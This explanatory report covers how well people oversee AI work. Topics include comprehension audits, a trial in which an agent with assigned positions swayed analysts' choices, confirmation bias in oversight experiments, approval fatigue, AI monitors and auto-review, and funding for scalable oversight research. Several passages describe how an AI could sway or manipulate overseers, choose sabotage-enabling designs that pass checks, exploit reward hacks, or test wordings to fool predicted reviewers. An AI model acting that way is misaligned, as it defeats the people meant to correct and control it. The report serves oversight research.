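Even if people approve every result, they may not understand it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Under its definition, a person supervises such work and approves the output but doesn't have to understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield published in October 2026, proposes examining the people responsible to check that they understand the work.

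They found signs of declining attention in more than 2,000 open-source AI code repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for code with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other code. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, so this is only indirect evidence that people understand less.

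A comprehension audit covers one contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a company trains its models. Independent auditors working inside the company choose some contributions at random and others because of signs of poor human review. They study the work, then call in the team at short notice for an oral examination of about 90 minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

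Suppose agents have found a training method that makes a model less deceptive. The auditors might ask what data the agents built, what counts as deception in the benchmarks, why the agents dropped other approaches, and how the team interpreted any odd results. Different team members can answer different questions, as long as someone can answer each one. The team has to show that it understood the work when it approved it, so studying the work just before the audit shouldn't count. Nobody has to explain why the neural network behaves as it does, because researchers don't know.

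If the team fails an audit, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors confirm the gap is closed. If the gap is in a less important area, the team gets a conditional pass with a deadline. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. Failing an audit is not supposed to affect anyone's performance review.

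Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of including at least one failure, but if the rate is one in twenty, 45 audits are needed for the same chance. A delayed release would probably cost a company far more than the audits themselves.

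The audits test understanding, so a team doesn't fail for poor scientific judgement. A team could perfectly explain all ten studies in the example, including the assumption the studies share, and still pass despite wrongly trusting that assumption. The auditors can recommend that the team reconsider, but the work goes ahead.

Auditors need to be as expert as the staff they examine, and few such people are available. Auditors may also depend on the company for income or access, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Companies in a race also have a reason to weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer legally required audits by auditors the company can't choose.

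Neither the method nor its grading standards have been tested. The proposed trial would have no binding consequences and would mainly measure the cost and whether auditors agree. If the auditors found no gaps in understanding, that could mean the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

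## How human judgement holds up beside a capable AI agent

Researchers who can explain every choice in their work may not have made those choices themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with AI agents, the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. They gave 50 professional analysts an agent that favoured one side of every decision, and a coin flip determined which side.

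### An agent with a coin-flip opinion

The analysts practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. In the task, a fictional farming cooperative had offered its members an advisory service, and some farms had joined. The analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then advise the board whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

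To reach an estimate, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the share of analysts who sided with the agent on each choice.

| Decision | One option | Other option | Sided with the agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92 |
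| How to weight farms | All equally | By how much they produce | 90 |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time, against farms that didn't join | Levels, adjusted for other differences | 82 |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | The whole membership | 81 |

Any one of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold.

The agent had hidden instructions to raise its assigned side and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the data clearly went against it. None of the analysts guessed that the agent's opinions had been assigned, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

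Across the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which side the agent took, so the figure would be about 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent backed it than when the agent backed the other one (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This means that the agent's side determined roughly 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took, and half of those choices matched the agent's side by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

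The agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent spoke. When the agent then argued for the other side, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when the agent agreed (a published gap of 53 points, after rounding). One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and wrote out a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for changing two of the decisions, and the analyst told it to go ahead.

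Analysts were swayed as readily by the case for one option as by the case for the other, so their judgement depended on which case they heard. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not a failing, but the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and few analysts made it do so.

### How four choices settled the recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. The agent had less direct influence here. Of the analysts whose agent favoured extending the service, 54% recommended extending it, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). They also estimated that the agent's lean made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation that contradicted their own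 estimate, but this was even less certain (p = 0.110). Fifty people are too few to measure effects of this size.

By that stage there was less for the agent to influence, because an analyst who already had an estimate mostly had to check whether it cleared the threshold. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict the recommendations from the four earlier coin flips alone. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, their predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

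This makes it harder to rely on a final human sign-off. A reviewer who reads the recommendation will find that it follows from the estimate. If she checks each step for mistakes, she may find none, because both options were sound.

### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had resisted it at least once (71 versus 73 on a 100-point scale).

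The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks. The analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people normally answer that question by giving reasons without saying where they heard them. Someone who had learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't have cited the textbook. The more practical finding is that a reader can't tell from a written justification whose judgement it records. These analysts might well have passed a comprehension audit, since they knew what they had chosen and could give a good reason for it.

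The pattern predates AI agents. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers showed houses to estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, and altered the listing prices. The altered prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. 凤凰网科技 reports that among Anthropic's analysts, too, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably change the effect, though with a sample of 50, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

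The 86% may not generalise far. The researchers told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent may do so less forcefully. They used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and an agronomist might have had firmer views about what to measure. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience of data analysis.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the data, whichever analysis gives the best result. Late registration would be a concern for a borderline finding, but it is hard to imagine a choice of analysis that would turn 50% agreement into 86%.

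### Deferring when there is no right answer

When raters in the fact-checking trials over-relied on an AI system, they accepted wrong answers, which researchers could count. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, neither option was wrong. An analyst with no strong view could reasonably defer to the agent, as they might to a well-informed colleague, and even an analyst who followed it every time made no measurable mistake. The trial therefore can't show how many analysts would have followed the agent into a bad decision.

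Deference of this kind does its harm mainly across many analyses. An agent with no assigned side still had preferences, and in 91% of runs it picked the same five options. Consider two teams that make the four analytical decisions independently, each as likely to choose one option as the other. They will match on all four about one time in 16. If both use the same agent and follow it 86% of the time, they will match about one time in three:

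$$(0.86^2 + 0.14^2)^4 \approx 0.33$$

A reader who sees the two teams agree will think the result is robust, even though much of the agreement comes from the agent. The true effect may be smaller, because an agent left to itself may not argue its side so hard. According to 凤凰网科技, the researchers warn of false consensus and of AI safety reviews that are less independent than they seem. The ten alignment studies with one hidden assumption would be an example if the same agent had suggested it to all ten teams.

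### The analysts who worked without the agent

Eleven more analysts did the task without the agent and performed much worse. Blind reviewers found serious flaws in the method or code of six of the 11 analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

This comparison doesn't appear to have been randomised. The coin flips decided only the agent's opinions, and 凤凰网 reports that the 11 participants without an agent chose to work without AI. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand tries, but the two groups may have differed from the start. People who turn down an AI agent may, for instance, be less used to modern coding tools or less willing to spend time on the task. The group of 11 is also so small that its true rate of serious flaws could be anywhere from about a quarter to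 four-fifths.

Even so, the agent very likely helped, because a strong coding agent can find and fix bugs and misapplied methods. An organisation that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence could therefore end up with opinions that were more independent but based on more analyses with errors. It would need a way to keep agents checking the work while limiting their influence over open questions.

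### Confirmation bias and the "defer if unsure" strategy

When questions have right answers, researchers can test whether people are overseeing a model or just trusting it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment. Bowman and colleagues thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

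The conversations about MMLU exam questions don't fit that explanation. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They did best when they sent none. Restarting the conversation, which participants had described as a way to check the model's answers, was also associated with lower accuracy. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

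This doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, since people naturally ask more about hard questions. But it does suggest a simpler explanation, that participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. If a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and the model is right on a share $a$ of the rest, this strategy gives an accuracy of

$$k + (1-k)\,a$$

Bowman and colleagues' published averages are consistent with people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Unaided participants scored 57.2% on questions with four options, which means they knew about 43% of the answers if they guessed the others. The model alone scored 65.6%. If it did equally well on the questions people didn't know, deferring to it on those would give a score of about 80%. People with the model scored 75.4%. The model probably did somewhat worse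 on the questions people found hard, so this strategy could account for the whole gain even if nobody caught a mistake in the model's reasoning.

People add less accuracy as models improve. People who know 43% of the answers add about 15 points to the accuracy of a model that is right 65.6% of the time, but only about two points if the model is right 95% of the time. In both cases, they catch errors only on questions they could have answered unaided, whereas developers want scalable oversight for the questions people can't answer themselves.

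A trial of an oversight protocol therefore needs to show that people using it do better than people who simply defer when unsure, and that this advantage holds with harder questions and stronger models. A participant pool that already knows much of the material can make a weak protocol look good. Recchia and colleagues found no such problem in the other half of the 2022 experiment, which used questions about long stories. Participants had no time to read the stories, so they could not have known the answers in advance, and the gain there still needs another explanation.

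They also ran two experiments, using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the smaller one, 192 people recruited through Prolific could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering, and half of them also saw arguments for both answers. Those who could only chat were right 69% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting the model's own answer, which was right 75% of the time.

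The main experiment gave people better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read an answer written by GPT-4 and could spend time checking it online. Half of them also received research questions from the same model, meant to lead them to evidence about whether its answer was right. This help gave no overall advantage. (The researchers had planned the study to detect about four extra correct answers out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.)

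In both groups, people grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, is a likely cause. A participant who has read a fluent answer from a usually reliable model may search for the facts it mentions, find them, and never discover the exception that makes the answer wrong. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple protocols, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger ones such as multi-turn debate.

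An expert who works with a single agent has no opposing advocate to point out what the agent omitted. The agent in Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial swayed experts' judgements while following rules against lying and hiding results, which a misaligned agent might not follow.

### Whether overseeing wears people down

The evidence so far comes from people who are new to the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

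Someone using an AI agent has to supervise it while pursuing her own goal. She must follow its plan, the tools it uses and the reasons it gives, which arrive faster than she can read, and keep approving its requests. After enough harmless requests, she stops reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues point out that rules requiring human oversight describe what an overseer should be able to do but contain little about whether anyone can do it at every decision.

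They also see a risk that poor oversight will reinforce itself if developers train models on approvals from overseers who have stopped paying attention.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues collects other people's studies, which vary in strength. One found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it falls well short of showing that anyone oversees an agent badly. A result from medicine bears more directly on oversight. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled were worse at finding difficult cancers with the tool. This shows that a tool can mislead experts while they are using it, but not that their own skill has faded.

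Anthropic ran a controlled trial to test whether people learn less when AI helps them. It recruited 52 software developers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and only one of the two groups had an AI assistant. That group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an overseer most needs.

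Quiz scores seemed to depend on how the developers used the assistant. The four who had it do the whole task averaged 39%. Seven asked it only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two let it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own way of working, so the more motivated ones may have asked better questions.

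The trial measured whether developers failed to gain a skill, rather than whether they lost one they already had. Because they took the quiz straight after the task, we can't tell what they would have known a month later. For oversight, though, a developer who never learns a library is in much the same position as one who has forgotten it. The experts in the trials of human judgement learned their trade mostly without AI agents, but their successors may learn it with them.

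### Remedies, tested and untested

One proposal from the judgement-call trial is that agents should ask for the person's view before giving their own. In the trial, when analysts had already stated a preference, changing the agent's side altered their choice by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. Stating a view first may help a little, but 53 points is still a large effect. The comparison also wasn't randomised, and people who state a view early probably hold firmer views to begin with. A proper test would ask a random half of the analysts to state their view before the agent gave its own.

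The agent could also give the best argument for each option. Recchia and colleagues tested a version of this in their smaller experiment. Participants who saw arguments for both answers scored 73%, against 69% for those who didn't, but they did no better than the model alone. Debate trials have given mixed results, and people were worse at catching a model's errors when they saw a list of candidate answers with arguments. All these experiments used questions with right answers. Nobody has yet tried two-sided arguments on open decisions like those in the farming task, where the aim would be to make people's choices depend less on the agent's opinion.

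A third approach gives the decision to a person who hasn't read the agent's arguments. Google DeepMind collected human and AI verdicts separately in its routing experiments, and people corrected some of the AI rater's errors. For a judgement call, a colleague could see the data and the list of options but not the agent's conversation with the analyst. A fresh copy of the same agent would be a poor substitute because the agent consistently picked the same options.

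Turner wants agents to make their choices explicit and to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how the conclusions would change under the alternatives, which an agent can easily test. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and the agent could run them all and report how many clear the board's threshold. If 15 do, it hardly matters who made the choices, but if eight do, the board can see that it has a decision to make. No one has to resist persuasion for this to work, but the list of decisions must be complete, and an agent that draws it up could leave one out.

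For long-term use, Mitchell and colleagues propose pauses at important points, displays that help an overseer catch up on the agent's work, rotation between tasks, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice without AI. They adapt these ideas from research on older automation and don't test them on people who oversee AI agents. Anthropic's Trio trial suggests that asking an assistant for explanations could preserve some learning, but no one has randomly assigned developers to ask for them.

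Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out broader conditions. An overseer needs enough understanding to see when something is wrong and enough control to change it. Her organisation has to give her the role explicitly, train her for it and allow her enough time. Without these conditions, she is responsible for preventing harm but has no real power to do so. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drew up a similar list from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Users needed to know what the agent could do, see what it was doing, be able to control it and step in early enough. Passi and Singh argue that companies that build and deploy agents must share this work with the user.

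These conditions are sensible, but the 50 analysts met many of them. They had relevant training, could question the agent and had the final say. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how much it reduces harm, and the analysts' oversight might look effective by that definition because they submitted few seriously flawed analyses. Showing how much of the judgement was theirs would require a separate measure.

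Gaube and colleagues' framework calls for overseers who study a system's behaviour across many tasks, as well as people who check each output as it appears. No single analyst could have noticed that a coin flip had decided her agent's opinions, but someone who compared all 50 analyses with the agents' conversations could have seen the pattern quickly. Such an overseer could look for a default preference in the same way.

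## Is scalable oversight under-explored?

Several organisations that work on scalable oversight call it neglected, but they are raising money and hiring, which gives them a reason to say so. The claim combines shortages of people, money, theory, practical use and studies with human judges. The evidence is strongest for a shortage of human studies, especially studies with specialists. Money was short until recently but no longer seems to be the main constraint.

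### More money, few experienced people

Nobody seems to publish a count of the people working on scalable oversight. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and that the number was growing by about 21% a year. It grouped scalable oversight with work on jailbreaks and other topics under miscellaneous research.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey by Arb Research, gives a finer breakdown. The last two rows below are kinds of interpretability research, included for comparison.

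| Research agenda | Papers and posts listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 6 | no estimate |
| Weak-to-strong training | 4 | 2–20 |
| AI systems supervising the improvement of others | 8 | 1–10 |
| AI systems explaining others | 5 | 15–30 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 | 5–10 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |

Roughly 23 to 70 people work on the oversight agendas, plus an unknown number on debate. These numbers are guesses. The surveyors spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they will have missed unpublished work inside companies. One commenter said the entry on their group's research listed papers that didn't exist.

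Funding has grown quickly. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research* records a $100,000 grant to a professor, Samet Oymak, one of three grants for such work. Recent grants from the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, are far larger. Sampura reports an initial $11 million, including $7 million for the first year. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. That grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Only part of it is for scalable oversight, because Resolution will also fund other kinds of alignment research with it.

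UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, a fund with public and private backers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and about one in 13 succeeded. The fund covers all of alignment, though (one example project is about making training more predictable), and UK AISI doesn't report how much went to oversight. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

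Experienced researchers are harder to find than applicants. Coefficient Giving mentioned how few there were when it explained its support for Sampura. Jain had asked for a small grant to cover research expenses, and the funder told him to come back with a more ambitious proposal. Resolution says a shortage of people who could help found research teams is delaying the use of available money. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and admits it may worsen the shortage, since it will recruit from the same pool and doesn't plan to hire people who need much mentoring.

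Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far and Sampura's main one, so one organisation's judgement heavily influences which kinds of oversight research grow next.

### Theory and open problems

Resolution says that company safety research has narrowed to a few, mostly experimental approaches, a claim that partly serves to justify its own existence. It says no large organisation devoted to alignment theory existed before it, though smaller ones are growing. Arb Research's survey lists 65 papers and posts across nine theoretical agendas, but only four of them, those on asymptotic guarantees, directly address how to prove that an oversight process works. Theorists have therefore been fairly active in alignment but have paid little attention to oversight.

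Practitioners may have had good reasons to ignore some of the theory. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk in which Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have little to do with how developers train and deploy models. He wanted proposals to make testable predictions and require a realistic amount of computation. Prover-estimator debate, for example, still needed trials with existing models. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open problems, notes that positive results beyond a two-turn exchange have been hard to obtain even with leading models. Small laboratories can't easily produce such results if the effects appear only in very large models.

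The same list includes a problem called exploitable search, and UK AISI knew of no prior work on any of the questions it names under this problem. Most oversight methods try to ensure that individual answers are correct. But a programming task has many correct solutions, and a misaligned system could keep choosing the ones that suit its own ends. Suppose a thousand designs meet a specification and ten of them would make a later break-in easier. A system that chose at random would pick one of the ten about 1% of the time. A misaligned system could pick one every time, and a judge who checked only whether the design met the specification would approve it. The proposed remedies force the system to vary its choices so that they can't consistently serve a hidden aim.

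A long list of open questions is only weak evidence that a topic is neglected. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, for example, warns that it covers some topics in more detail because AISI's staff and collaborators had already worked on them.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* lists work its researchers would like to see, much of which the company lacks the capacity to do itself. It calls the question of whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted underexplored. It describes existing work on recursive oversight, a family of methods that includes recursive reward modelling, as substantial and recommends more.

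Anthropic also asks for better ways to study overseers that make systematic mistakes a model can learn to exploit. It suggests test cases where researchers know the true quality of each answer, so they can check whether a new method brings the overseer's scores closer to it.

### Oversight already in use

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites debate research as an example of the field's progress, but finds no documented production use of oversight protocols at leading AI companies. OpenAI does use simpler methods.

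*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer comments on every internal pull request (a proposed change to a program). Trębacz (2025) presented it as scalable oversight in practice in a talk with the same title. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that a separate monitor reads the records of internal coding agents after each session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, in which an AI agent decides whether another agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works.

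| System | What the AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Code reviewer | Comments on every internal change | Decides whether to act on the comments |
| Session monitor | Looks for suspicious behaviour afterwards | Investigates the cases it flags |
| Auto-review | Approves or refuses an agent's action | Nothing at the moment of decision |

The code reviewer's published figures show that developers find it useful. More than 80% of their reactions were positive, and ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that they changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Neither figure measures how many bugs it misses. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, since developers lose trust in a tool that raises too many. A reviewer that missed 60 of 100 bugs could still be very popular if it raised only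 four false alarms. The reviewer also uses the same model as the agent that writes the code, so the two may share blind spots. Trębacz warned that developers could come to rely on it too much.

Meanwhile, people are reading less of the code themselves. *Comprehension Audits* quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a stage of AI adoption that Anthropic has reached, in which people step in only when something unusual happens.

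### Does AI-only rating count?

If scalable oversight means any way of supervising AI systems on work that unaided people can't judge, all three OpenAI systems can qualify, and the claim that nobody uses it is wrong. Some people think its purpose is to extend human judgement. One forum commenter on Sampura's launch, for example, asked whether scaling human oversight wasn't the basic premise of the field. On that view, the code reviewer counts because a developer still makes the decision, but Auto-review doesn't because it replaces the user's approval.

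How much research counts as scalable oversight also depends on the definition. Papers on AI raters appear constantly, but many concern tasks that people or programs can already judge. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared many designs on tasks that included rating the toxicity and sentiment of sentences. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested panels of AI judges that accept a database query only if every judge agrees, and it could establish the right answer by running the query. Such studies help an overseer who is short of time or money much more than one who cannot judge the answer.

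These methods are difficult to extend to harder tasks because researchers need something to check the AI rater against. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* acknowledges that the reference answers for its accuracy task came partly from agreement among the AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) says most existing systems either treat an AI judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. There can therefore be a large literature on AI raters but little knowledge of how to oversee work that people can't judge.

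### Few trials with people, fewer with specialists

Sampura says that most research on scalable oversight uses AI systems in place of human judges because this makes experiments cheaper and faster, and because many researchers expect the role of humans to shrink. Arb Research's survey gives this some support, since it has no separate entry for combining human and AI judges, and its entry on the quality of human preference data lists only five papers and posts.

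Human trials do exist. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) noted that earlier studies of methods such as debate had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories, and studied code review instead. At least eight trials since 2025 have tested people who judge or decide with an AI system's help, including the fact-checking experiments and Carro's debates. But nearly all the participants were crowd workers or freelancers, with the exception of the 50 professional analysts in Anthropic's trial.

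In 2025, the Alignment Project published a list of questions about human judges. Carro and colleagues have since tested two of its suggestions, weighting judgements by confidence and letting judges talk to one another. Other suggestions are harder to test. In 2020, Barnes and Paul Christiano found that debaters could win by using ambiguous language and then changing what they claimed to have meant. Their remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of its opponent. Researchers can do this easily with software but can't restore a human debater's earlier state of mind.

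Another proposal on the list is to test human auditors who look for rare sabotage in mostly harmless work, where it is hard to stay attentive. If one item in 1,000 is sabotage and an auditor reviews 50 a day, she will find at most one case every 20 working days on average. Observing 30 cases would take about 600 days of auditing. Researchers could plant more sabotage to save time, but then it would no longer be rare, and the auditors might find it easier to stay alert.

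Researchers also know little about how human review should grow with the amount of AI output. The *Comprehension Audits* paper found no literature on this for large volumes of code and experiments. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) offers a partial answer for benchmark scores. It proposes that an AI system rate every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings on the kinds of item where the AI system's ratings poorly predict theirs. Kim's formulas estimate how large the sample has to be. She also found very little guidance on how much human oversight to keep. Such a sample measures average quality and doesn't require anyone to understand the work as a whole.

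### Why human trials remain rare

Crowd workers' pay is a fairly small obstacle. Shi and colleagues' 35,613 human judgements would take about 2,400 hours at four minutes each. They would cost about £24,000 before fees at £9.95 an hour, the average pay for raters in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* Specialists at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid safety researchers for their ideas, would cost about $356,000 for the same hours. An organisation with Sampura's budget could afford that, but most academic groups could not.

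Human trials also take time to set up. Manifund's *Human-AI Complementarity for Identifying Harm* describes Jain's plan to create a new rating platform because the ones academics use have many problems. As models improve, fewer datasets are hard enough for these trials, and a year-long trial may test help from a model that few people still use.

When a new model appears, researchers can rerun an AI-only experiment, but a trial of AI assistance needs new human judgements. Judgements from unaided people stay useful for longer, because anyone can compare them with a new model's answers. Sharing human data would therefore make it more worthwhile to collect, but Shi and colleagues haven't released their ratings.

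Modest results have also discouraged researchers, including some of Jain's colleagues at DeepMind, and their decision to focus on other work may have been reasonable. The trials so far give little reason to expect much from crowd workers and simple routing rules, but they provide far less evidence about specialists or about routers that can spot an AI system's confident mistakes.

Better oversight also makes better products, so companies will fund some of it without any special concern for safety. A code reviewer that catches bugs improves a coding service. But companies have little commercial reason to look for faults that neither tests nor customers notice, so research on those faults probably depends more on outside funding or regulation. For example, when developers repeatedly fix the reward hacks they find, the hardest ones to catch may remain, and UK AISI knew of no earlier work that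 modelled this process.

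## The arguments for keeping human judgement, and the objections

More trials with human judges are worth funding only if people can still contribute once AI systems judge most work better than they do. Jain and Jacob, who founded Sampura, accept that AI may turn out to be the best judge of AI. There are at least five arguments for keeping people involved, but only some would still hold if AI judges became more accurate than people at everything.

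### People as the source of information about values

*Human-AI Complementarity* argues that people are more accurate than any AI system about human preferences, by definition. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system is aligned with human values only if it acts in ways that people would endorse.
2. What people would endorse is a fact about people, and it changes over time and in new situations.
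3. Developers therefore have to keep asking people to find out whether a system is aligned.

A commenter on an online forum objected that people are inconsistent, and that their conclusions shift with what they have read and how someone frames the question. Bridgers replied for the team that an action isn't in line with human values if nobody would endorse it, even with plenty of time and good information. The team was not claiming that any random group of people could state its values well. The commenter agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but the two disagreed over whether anyone has to keep consulting them.

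Bridgers's example was a constitution, the written principles that an AI system follows. Suppose a carefully chosen group discusses how an assistant should treat teenagers, and says that privacy matters. The AI system drafts a rule that the assistant must never tell parents anything, and shows how the rule would work in several situations. In one, a girl plans to meet someone she knows only online. The group objects to keeping this from her parents, an exception nobody had thought to mention. The AI system revises the rule, and if the exception conflicts with something the group said earlier, it can ask them to reconsider.

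The commenter's best objection was that a committee is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict the committee's response to each draft and use that as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, the actual meeting adds nothing. The commenter thought relying on the prediction might even be safer, because real people in a room are easier to manipulate.

Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the predictions were accurate. One way to check is to have the system record its predictions for 200 drafts, then convene real committees and compare. The developer also needs to know how well committees agree with each other. Let $q$ be the chance that a committee reaches the verdict most committees would reach on a yes-or-no question, and suppose $q$ is the same for every draft. Two separate committees then agree with probability

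$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

If two committees agree 80% of the time, the chance $q$ that a committee reaches the usual verdict is about 0.89. A system that always predicted the usual verdict would match a real committee only about 89% of the time, so a developer who required 95% would reject even the best possible predictor.

Current models seem well short of that limit, at least on one kind of judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could match experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before settling on scores. On the 92 pairs left after filtering for confident labels, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher agrees with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on so few pairs. Judging research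 differs from judging values, though, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

A good score on random drafts wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the system does extremely well in a test, wrongly predicting approval for only one in 100 of the drafts that a real committee would reject. If it then searches through 10,000 such drafts for ones it predicts will pass, it will still find about 100. The developer therefore has to convene committees to judge the drafts the system chose, as well as random ones.

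Predicting a committee's judgement doesn't remove the danger of manipulation. An accurate prediction includes the committee's mistakes, so a draft that would mislead the real members would also pass the predicted review. The system could also test thousands of wordings against the prediction without anyone noticing, which it could hardly do with a real committee.

Bridgers conceded that if the checks went well, developers could consult people much less often. Some checks would have to continue, because values change and systems drift. The objection is therefore a good argument against asking people about every decision, but it doesn't show that developers could stop asking altogether.

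### Different mistakes as independent evidence

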